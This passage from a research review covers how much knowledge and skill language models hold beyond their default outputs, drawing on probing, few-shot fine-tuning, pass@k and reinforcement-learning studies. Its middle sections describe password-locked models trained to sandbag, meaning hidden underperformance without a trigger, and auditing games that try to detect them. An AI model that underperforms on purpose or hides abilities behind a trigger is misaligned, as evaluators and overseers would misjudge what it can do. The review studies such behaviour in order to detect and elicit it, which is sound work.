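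One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Google's Gemma model gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent and "Volvo" about 1 per cent. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all the wrong ones. $K$ was 3/8 when measured by probability and 1 when measured by the probe.

The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every incorrect one. Repeated failure to produce a fact is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it.

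Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, though, and the experimenters had to supply the correct answers that the model never wrote. Greedy decoding scored 21.2 per cent, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent if the missing correct answers had been added to the samples. Ordinary sampling therefore failed to produce much of the knowledge that the probe detected.

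Later work suggests that some knowledge of this kind is hidden only by default, because reasoning or a different prompt brings it out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the models answered more questions correctly at least once in 100 attempts, in some cases nearly twice as many. Most of the questions were simple and needed no chain of deduction. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 on another. Extra computation alone therefore helped, as did related facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, even when reasoning was off and the researchers supplied those facts. The prompt matters too. *Improving Parametric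 Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can by default, even though they need no instruction to think step by step in mathematics or coding.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for stored facts without examining the model's internals, so they could include commercial systems. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. A fact counted as known only if the model also answered four plain questions about it, two of them reversed so that the subject became the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Without reasoning, models at this level failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts.

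Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test, 99 per cent of facts would count as encoded and 66 per cent as known, even with no difference between storage and recall. In practice the test results are not independent, so the distortion is probably smaller.

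Better evidence comes from letting the models reason before answering. Models trained to reason then recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they had not known, but at most about 20 per cent of the unknown facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it chose from a list, a difference that missing knowledge would not explain.

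*LUMOS* (2026) objects that studies of what models know rarely check the models' training data. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to train on it, which is a reasonable but indirect way to infer what a model was trained on. Without access to the training data, an experimenter may mistake a model's good guess for a stored fact.

These results concern knowledge, and a model that recalled every fact could still write mediocre essays. But they show that a model's first answer can show less than it has learned, and that this gap doesn't always disappear as models grow. Calderon and colleagues found that in Google's Gemma 3 family, growth from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts the model had failed to encode from 85 to 23 per cent, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

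### Whether the probe does the work

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn the task from them instead of reading a result that the model had computed. To check for this, Karvonen trained the same probes on a network with random weights. The accuracy of the skill probe fell from 90.5 to 69.3 per cent, and the accuracy of a probe for what stands on each square of the board fell from 99.6 to 74.7 per cent. Even random weights pass on some information about the input, so the fair baseline for the skill probe is about 69 per cent, not 50, and the other 21 points depend on what the network learned.

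Another control is to test the probe on material unlike its training examples. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) removed test questions from the probe's training set. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, because a question about one spouse reveals the answer to the same question about the other. A probe might still learn to give higher scores to answers that the model is likely to write, but this would have lowered the scores of the correct answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

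In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) raise a different objection, that supposedly hidden knowledge may be visible in the model's output probabilities. They gave a 600-million-parameter model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time. A probe, tested on forms of argument that were not in its training data, scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one 96 per cent of the time.

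The model's preference for "yes" over "no" ranked the conclusions correctly 89 per cent of the time. It favoured "yes" in every case, but more strongly when the conclusion was valid. Subtracting one fixed amount from this preference raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by removing the bias towards "yes", and they hardly changed how well the model ranked the conclusions. This bias is a very simple behavioural default, and its removal suggests how worked examples can raise a score without teaching the skill. In a model of 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities shrank to less than one percentage point.

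A fixed bias can't explain the *Inside-Out* result, because $K$ measures only the order of the answers, and subtracting the same amount from every score leaves that order unchanged. But the study compared its trained probe with only three external scores, none of which was trained on examples. A better prompt or one with worked examples might have closed some of the gap. The same caution applies to *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026). It reports that a small Llama model scored 0.93 out of 1 at detecting parallel phrasing with a probe, but 0.18 with a prompt. The probe's training examples may have conveyed the task better than the prompt did. On analogies between stories, the probe and the prompt scored about the same.

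Villuri and colleagues also tested whether their method would find knowledge where the model probably had none. They gave the model a description of a multi-step walk on a grid and asked whether a stated end point was right. On longer walks, the probe ranked right and wrong end points correctly 58 per cent of the time and the output probabilities did so 54 per cent of the time, so neither found much. On shorter walks, which the model could partly follow, the probe reached 70 per cent. If the probe had simply learned the task from its training examples, it should have done better on the longer walks.

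Even a sound probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes could read from the same activations both the correct option and the wrong one the model was about to choose. Showing that the model uses the information requires changing it and observing the effect on the output. Karvonen deleted a piece from the 16-layer model's internal picture of the board while leaving the record of moves alone. The share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent, so the model does use the internal picture to choose its moves.

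These controls work best on tasks with short answers. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions in their own words, ten visible properties of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see without a probe. To show that a model has unused ability behind a mediocre essay, researchers would need a probe that predicts quality better than such visible properties do, and they would then need to produce a better essay by changing the activations.

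## Models with a hidden ability, and fine-tuning on few examples

Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring out an ability that prompts have failed to reach, and researchers can see the result in the model's ordinary answers without interpreting its activations. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of a varied set of programming problems. A developer trains it on five good solutions, all to sorting problems, and it then solves 60 per cent of the set, including problems about calendars and maps. Five sorting programs don't contain the methods for those problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to solve them.

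A single example can sometimes supply what was missing, though. Suppose a model has to decode messages in which every letter has moved the same number of places along the alphabet. If it can shift letters but doesn't know the number, it will fail on almost every message. One decoded message is enough to fix that, because it teaches the model which of 25 shifts to use, a fact it needed to apply a skill it already had.

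Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure in bits how much a model takes from its training examples. They record the model's loss on each example before it trains on that example, subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

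Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model after $i-1$ examples, $\theta^*$ is the finished model, and the loss $\ell$ is the number of bits it takes to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finishes with a loss of 1. If the loss falls to 1 after the first example, the total is 1 bit. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 500 bits, even though the starting and final losses are the same as in the first case. A broad improvement suggests elicitation if it takes few bits and teaching if it takes many.

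The measure should still be interpreted with care. Donoway and colleagues point out that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, as the decoded message does. They also note that early examples may teach the model the answer format, which is separate from the skill.

### Building a model with a known hidden ability

To test whether success after fine-tuning on few examples indicates a hidden ability, researchers need models known to have one. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

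For programming, they began with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and fine-tuned it on solutions by GPT-4, which gave them a strong model. They then fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong one. Without this step, Pythia often made no real attempt at the problem. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the DeepSeek model on both sets of answers:

$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,\;y_{\text{weak}})\}\cup\{(\text{password}+x+\text{password},\;y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

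The resulting model gives strong answers to a problem $x$ when the password surrounds it, and otherwise answers like Pythia. To stop the model from reacting to any odd sentence, the team put a wrong password in 80 per cent of the weak examples. Experimenters can measure the model's ability by its score with the password, then test how much of that ability a method recovers without the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks, and kept the problems for locking, unlocking and testing separate.

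| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Recovery with good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek 7B | Pythia 1B | Most of the ability, often from one demonstration |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek 7B | Pythia 1B | Most of the ability, often from one demonstration |
| Explaining the fault in a program | DeepSeek 7B | Pythia 1B | Quick improvement, but short of the score with the password |
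| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Most of the ability, from a few hundred examples |

Training on one demonstration means repeating it several hundred times, and the test score determines the number of repetitions used. Even so, one solved mathematics problem can't teach a model to solve the varied problems in the test. The experiment therefore supports the inference, at least for abilities hidden in this way.

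Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions probably takes more examples because each answer carries little information. A choice among four options conveys at most 2 bits, so 300 answers convey at most 600 bits, while a single written solution contains hundreds of tokens. The team adds that long answers are harder to memorise. A developer who tries ten multiple-choice examples and sees no gain has therefore learned little about what the model can do.

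The shortfall in explaining faults had a different cause, the quality of the demonstrations. The strong model for that task was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers rather than supplying them, and it wrote better explanations than the reference ones used as demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's explanations instead, the locked model came very close to its score with the password.

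As a check, they also trained the locked models on a few of the weak model's answers. This should not have restored any of the hidden ability, but it slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. Some of the gain from light training can therefore come from disturbing the lock, whatever the examples contain. The effect was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, but it is a reason to include poor demonstrations as a control.

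### Whether the gain reaches other kinds of problem

The inference holds only if the gain extends to problems that the examples don't cover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with 512 demonstrations from a single area. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others about as well as training on all of them, and the same was true of levels of difficulty. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also restored the other. Transfer between exam subjects was more uneven.

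The gain generally carried over between areas even when each had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. The researchers suggest that correct answers in general remain more prominent to the model than correct answers in a particular area, such as biology. If so, light training strengthens a broad tendency to answer well, which would explain why a few examples can have such a large effect.

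Similarly, when the team left an area out of the locking data, the model still gave weak answers there, and unlocking it took about as many examples as usual. Training a model to do mediocre work in some fields can apparently make it do mediocre work in others.

### When nobody can supply good examples

A developer who wants better work than any available demonstration may still be able to recognise good answers. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning that start from the locked model's own weak answers. In expert iteration, the model answers 640 problems, a program keeps the 64 best answers, and the model trains on those before the next round. In another method, the model answers each problem twice and trains to favour the correct answer over the incorrect one.

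Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability on programming and on explaining faults when the weak answers were good enough to start from. Expert iteration can fill all 64 training examples with correct answers if 10 per cent of the model's answers are right, but if only 1 per cent are right, it finds about six correct answers and the other 58 are mistakes. Recovery was worse on competition mathematics, where Pythia-1B was so poor that the model imitating it seldom found a correct solution to learn from. Neither method recovered anything useful from a model locked to produce random text.

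A few mediocre demonstrations can give reinforcement learning a starting point. It often reached a high score in fewer steps after brief training on answers from a model of intermediate strength. But if reinforcement learning fails, the model may never have produced a good answer to reward, so the failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

### Larger models and other locks

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, repeated the single-demonstration test on larger models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team built two locked models, Cedar and Oak, from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and another team tried to identify them among unlocked models. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of computer-security challenges.

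Prompting misled the auditors. They tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, but these raised Cedar's scores less than they raised the scores of two models without a lock. A fairly wide search of prompts therefore failed to reveal an ability that Cedar had.

The auditors then trained models for many passes on one successful solution by Claude Opus 4 and kept the best-scoring version. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with the password. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised Oak's security score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Most of Oak's gain must have come from something other than removing the lock.

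Some models without a lock improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Another, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, and gained just as much when the single demonstration was a programming task. For the auditors, these gains were false alarms, but they bear directly on whether ordinary models underperform by default. A worked programming problem can hardly teach the content of unrelated reasoning questions, but it could teach the model to answer in a format that the scoring accepts. Keeping the best-scoring version also inflates the gain.

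In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), one demonstration was enough to teach the answer. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the winning moves, and almost every model scored near 100 per cent. Training Cedar on most of the other tasks significantly improved its performance on tasks it hadn't been trained on, but training it on this game did not. Oak's lock was different, because demonstrations from other tasks barely improved its security score. If a natural default is as narrow as Oak's lock, examples from a neighbouring field won't reveal it.

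Fine-tuning isn't always the better way to reach a hidden ability. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on versions of the Mistral model trained to answer wrongly without a password. Some versions were trained further with circuit breaking, which also changes the model's internal activations when the password is absent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

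| Method | Locked base model | Locked assistant | Base model with circuit breaking | Assistant with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the two models with an ordinary lock, five worked examples in the prompt did far better than fine-tuning, and so did starting the reply with a phrase that committed the model to giving the correct answer. On the base model with circuit breaking, the worked examples failed and fine-tuning succeeded. A developer who tried only one of these methods could have wrongly concluded that one of the models lacked the ability.

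Fine-tuning on very few examples also gives erratic results. In a separate test, Niyigaba and colleagues told models to underperform instead of training them to. Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU questions had a standard deviation of 19 points across five fine-tuning runs with four examples, and of 2 points with sixteen. This instability may partly explain the poor results in the table. Those results are also consistent with the findings of Greenblatt and colleagues, who needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples. Greenblatt and colleagues had also included a correctly answered example in their multiple-choice prompts during locking, so their model learned to answer badly despite it.

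### Whether a trained lock resembles a natural default

Developers add locks like these by fine-tuning a model that is already capable. Earlier research found that fine-tuning often makes superficial changes that further training easily undoes. A default learned in pretraining may be less superficial and harder to undo, because the model learned its skills and when to use them at the same time.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on small transformers of 18 million parameters. The task was to apply a chain of simple functions to four digits. The strong answers applied every function correctly, and the weak ones treated half of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. Some models learned the correct functions first and the lock afterwards, while others learned from both strong and weak answers from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still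 only a small number.

That experiment comes closest to a base model that learns from experts and novices at once. But it is a toy setup in which an explicit marker shows which kind of answer comes next, and ordinary text has no such marker.

Another variation made the lock more natural by tying it to the kind of prompt. The team trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. Training on a few good Spanish solutions was enough to restore its performance in Spanish, even though the model had seen only weak Spanish solutions during locking.

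Greenblatt and colleagues still warn that their results are less informative about ordinary underperformance than about deliberate hiding. They had trained their locked models specifically on strong answers to the task, which probably made those answers easier to bring back. Good answers may be much less prominent in an ordinary model, so bringing them out may take more examples. A broad gain from a few examples is therefore still good evidence of a default, but no gain in an ordinary model is weaker evidence of a capacity limit than it would be in a locked one.

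### Learning from a weaker teacher

Good demonstrations are hardest to find when the model may be better than its teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. A strong model trained this way may copy its teacher's errors or outperform its teacher.

Whether the student copies the teacher's errors should depend largely on whether they follow a pattern, as with scattered and shared errors in the theory of imitation. A student that can already calculate dates correctly can't predict a teacher's scattered mistakes, so it fits the labels best by giving the correct dates. If the teacher always ignores leap years, enough training will teach the student to ignore them too.

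Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a model of intermediate strength. The locked models did better than Llama, perhaps because its errors were too hard to imitate fully. But they often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many of Llama's answers they were trained on. Anyone judging the locked models by this result alone would have underestimated them. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this point to Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

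Experiments with the locked models gave little evidence that stopping training early can bring out the better ability before the student learns the teacher's mistakes. The models' scores rose above their eventual level only in mathematics, and only slightly.

### When the training set is large

When a model is fine-tuned on a large training set, success doesn't show that it already had the ability. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) reversed readers' preferences between human and model writing by fine-tuning models on authors' complete works. Ten novels of 100,000 words each provide a million words of the style that readers then judge. The model might already have been able to write such prose and needed only training to depart from its usual style, or it might have learned the author's vocabulary, rhythm and subjects from the books.

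The reversal does show that the network can represent such prose. To test whether the training drew out an existing ability or taught a new one, one could train on a few pages instead of an author's complete works and see how much of the gain remains. One could also test whether training on one author improves the model's writing in an unrelated style. Training a third model on equally long but undistinguished books would show how much of the gain comes from training on books at all.

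Comparisons between models raise the same difficulty. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding exam-like material to pretraining. They estimated the newer models' advantage $\theta$ at equal pretraining compute $C$ with the formula

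$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, $r$ is the score from guessing, $c_e$ marks the amount of compute at which models begin to beat guessing, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers gave every model the same task training, both leads shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

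The older models had evidently scored below what they could reach with training, but the training sets were large, with about 100,000 examples for multiple choice and 600,000 for mathematics. On MMLU, the newer models' lead almost disappeared without any such training when the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full answers, instead of asking it to pick from a list. The older models apparently knew about as much but were worse at the multiple-choice format, which is the kind of extra demand that Hu and Frank described.

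There was no such test for GSM8K. The older models may already have had the mathematical skill, or they may have learned it from 600,000 worked problems, as the newer models may have learned it during pretraining. The two groups scored equally after the same training, which shows that both could reach that level but not how much of the skill either had before.

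## Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

Researchers can test how much of a skill a model had before reinforcement learning by letting the original model try each problem many times. If it solves a problem once in 50 attempts and the trained model solves it every time, training has made the model reliable at something it could already sometimes do. If the original model never solves the problem, training may have added an ability. Both conclusions depend on how many attempts the experimenter allows and whether a model could guess the correct answer by luck.

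### What many attempts can show

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. Experimenters don't know $p$, so they make a larger number of attempts $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

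for each problem, then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 53 per cent. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many experiments is the true value. The simpler method of putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives a result that is too low on average.

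A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 73 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A user who asks once will almost always get a wrong answer, so the higher figure is a poor measure of the model's usefulness unless there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. But the model can produce a correct solution, which is evidence against a strict capacity limitation.

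That evidence is worthless if guessing would do as well. Eight random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Questions without listed options can have the same problem when $k$ is large. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. A claim of ability based on pass@k therefore needs either a test that is hard to pass by luck, such as running a program on many inputs, or a check of the reasoning.

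Repeated failure also doesn't mean that a model can't solve a problem. If a model fails all 64 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because $(1-0.046)^{64}$ is about 0.05. A model with a success rate of 1 per cent would fail all 64 attempts more often than not.

### Why training might only improve reliability

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers a problem several times, and a program checks each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the model's code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. A common version called GRPO scores each attempt against the average for all attempts at the same problem.

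As with the locked models, this training needs some successes to start from. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem with a 1 per cent chance of success each, all eight fail 92 per cent of the time, and the model then learns nothing directly from that problem. Training should therefore mostly strengthen solutions that the model already finds occasionally, an effect researchers call sharpening. It could still add ability if practice on easier problems carries over to harder ones.

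Sharpening can make a model solve fewer problems when it has many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10 per cent of attempts, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 per cent, while pass@64 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent. If training adds ability instead, the trained model should still be ahead with many attempts.

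### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics tests used base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples.

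The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at $k=128$. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

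The researchers checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model answered 25 such problems correctly and used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them. On AIME, it did so in five of six clear cases, too small a sample to conclude much from. The curves showed the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely.

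Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the reasoning a trained model uses already exists in its base model. They rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical answers. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves, because two problems are a small sample and an average can hide a rare but decisive step. In an answer of 500 tokens, a single token with a one-in-1,000 chance under the base model raises the perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent.

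Trained models that score below their base models at large $k$ may not have lost any skills. A model that no longer solves a problem in 256 attempts may still have the skill but be less likely to use it. When the trained model's temperature was raised until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Reduced variety therefore explains at most part of the gap.

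Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on reasoning written by a stronger one. The distilled model stayed well above its base model at every $k$ they compared. This fits the idea that demonstrations can supply solutions a model would rarely or never find by itself.

### Better sampling from the base model

If training mostly makes good solutions more probable, a better sampling method might achieve much of the same without training. Low temperature already does some of this, because it acts as a vote. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, developed a method that favours whole texts that the model finds probable, instead of favouring probable tokens one at a time. It aims to draw each text $x$ with a probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p$ is the model's own distribution and $\alpha$ is 4 in most of their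 tests. At each step, the chance of choosing token $x_t$ is then

$$p_{\text{pow}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})^{\alpha}\sum_{x_{>t}}p(x_{>t}\mid x_{\le t})^{\alpha}$$

The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The second depends on the possible continuations, and is larger the more their probability is concentrated in a few of them.

The first section's example of a program with two possible beginnings shows the difference. The more probable beginning led to ten equally likely programs, and the other usually led to one. With $\alpha=4$, sampling at the corresponding low temperature picks the more probable beginning 84 per cent of the time. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, picks the other 99 per cent of the time, so it nearly always produces the most probable program.

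Calculating the second factor exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation, so the method approximates it by rewriting. The model writes a block of text, then the program picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block. The program compares how probable the two versions are and decides whether to keep the new one, with some chance of keeping it even if it is less probable. It repeats this ten times before moving on to the next block and never checks whether the answer is right.

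The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved with a single answer. The same model was trained with GRPO on competition mathematics, the subject of the first test.

| Method | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
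| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On mathematics, low temperature alone gave about two thirds of the improvement that training gave, and power sampling gave nearly nine tenths. Power sampling's lead in programming could be due to chance, since the test had only 164 problems. On MATH500, power sampling's pass@k was higher than the GRPO model's for every $k$ above 1 and matched the base model's at large $k$. Neither method changed the weights, so most of what GRPO gained on these problems must have been available in the base model.

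The comparison depends on how well the reinforcement learning was done. On Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO raised the MATH500 score by less than one point and lowered the programming score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent, so power sampling's large lead over it is little evidence of how power sampling would compare with reinforcement learning done well. Phi-3.5-mini is also instruction-tuned, so it is not strictly a base model. Power sampling generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and later work has tried to make it more efficient. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain, and *Power-SMC* (2026) develops several candidate answers in parallel and drops the less promising ones.

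The gain may disappear on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied power sampling with the same settings to Qwen3-4B-Base. It scored 13.75 per cent on 30 problems from AIME 2025, against 13.33 for greedy decoding, and 10.00 on 90 older AIME problems, against 11.11. Power sampling also raised the share of answers that never reached a final result from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and roughly doubled the share ending in repetition. Searches for the most probable output often produce similar degenerate text. Favouring probable text helps only when the correct solutions are among the more probable ones, and they may not have been on AIME.

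### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

The main objection to the pass@k evidence is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The paper argues that training with checkable rewards promotes correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

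The choice of measure can make a large difference. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer in 2 per cent of attempts, but its reasoning is sound in only one in twenty of those. Pass@64 is then 73 per cent, while CoT-Pass@64 is about 6 per cent. If training made the reasoning sound every time without making correct answers more frequent, CoT-Pass@64 would rise to 73 per cent, but pass@64 would not change.

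The objection about guessing is strongest for tests with short numerical answers and very large $k$, such as AIME. It is weaker for GSM8K, where Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved. It also can't explain why base models overtook those trained with reinforcement learning in programming. Guessing may exaggerate the base models' lead in some tests, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

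### Agents that search for information

An agent is a model that can act, for example by searching a collection of documents, and use the results to choose its next action. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that pass@k misses part of what an agent can do. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. An agent allowed only one search can't do this however many times it tries, unless it already knows part of the answer. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), therefore varies both the number of attempts $k$ and the number of rounds of interaction $T$ in each attempt.

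Researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, with reinforcement learning and another to imitate expert searches, using the same 200 problems for both. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The search tasks allowed up to five rounds.

| Task | Original model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
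| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the last task, the original model scored slightly higher with one attempt, at 36.3 per cent against 33.5, but the model trained by reinforcement learning overtook it as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. Yue and colleagues found the opposite. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do.

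The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Training added five problems to the list of those solved and removed one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, three problems were gained and three lost, which suggests how much the list can change by chance. The evidence for a difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is stronger. On the dependent searches, nine problems were solved only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

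Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the original model can't solve in any number of attempts. No finite test can establish this, and 64 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of several per cent. They attribute the gain to training having shifted probability towards better strategies that the original model already used. Both models also stopped improving after two rounds of searching, so the trained model had become better at turning two searches into a correct answer but had not learned to carry out longer searches.

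*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports a larger effect. The researchers trained agents based on GLM 4.5 Air to search large collections of documents. On a biomedical report-writing task, they measured max@k, the best score among $k$ attempts. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the original model's best in 16, and scores rose at every $k$ tested. The researchers take this as evidence that training went beyond sharpening. But the comparison stops at 16 attempts, and in Yue and colleagues' tests the base models often needed more than that to match the trained models.

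For a second agent, the researchers tracked individual search questions. The trained agent solved 37.2 per cent of the questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts at least once. It could not have memorised the answers, because the researchers had left these questions out of the training. But 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17 per cent. If the original model had a 3 per cent chance of solving each of these questions per attempt, it would solve 39 per cent of them at least once in another 16 attempts. Running the original model again would show how much of the trained agent's 37.2 per cent was due to chance.

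Another test in *KARL* shows more clearly what the agent learned. When a search grows long, the agent summarises what it has found. The original model scored 0.44 with its own summaries and 0.54 with the trained agent's. The trained agent scored 0.57 with its own summaries but only 0.46 with the original model's. Most of the improvement therefore came from better summaries. The original model might already have been able to write summaries that good on some attempts, but *KARL* didn't test this.

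### Short training, long training and an early start

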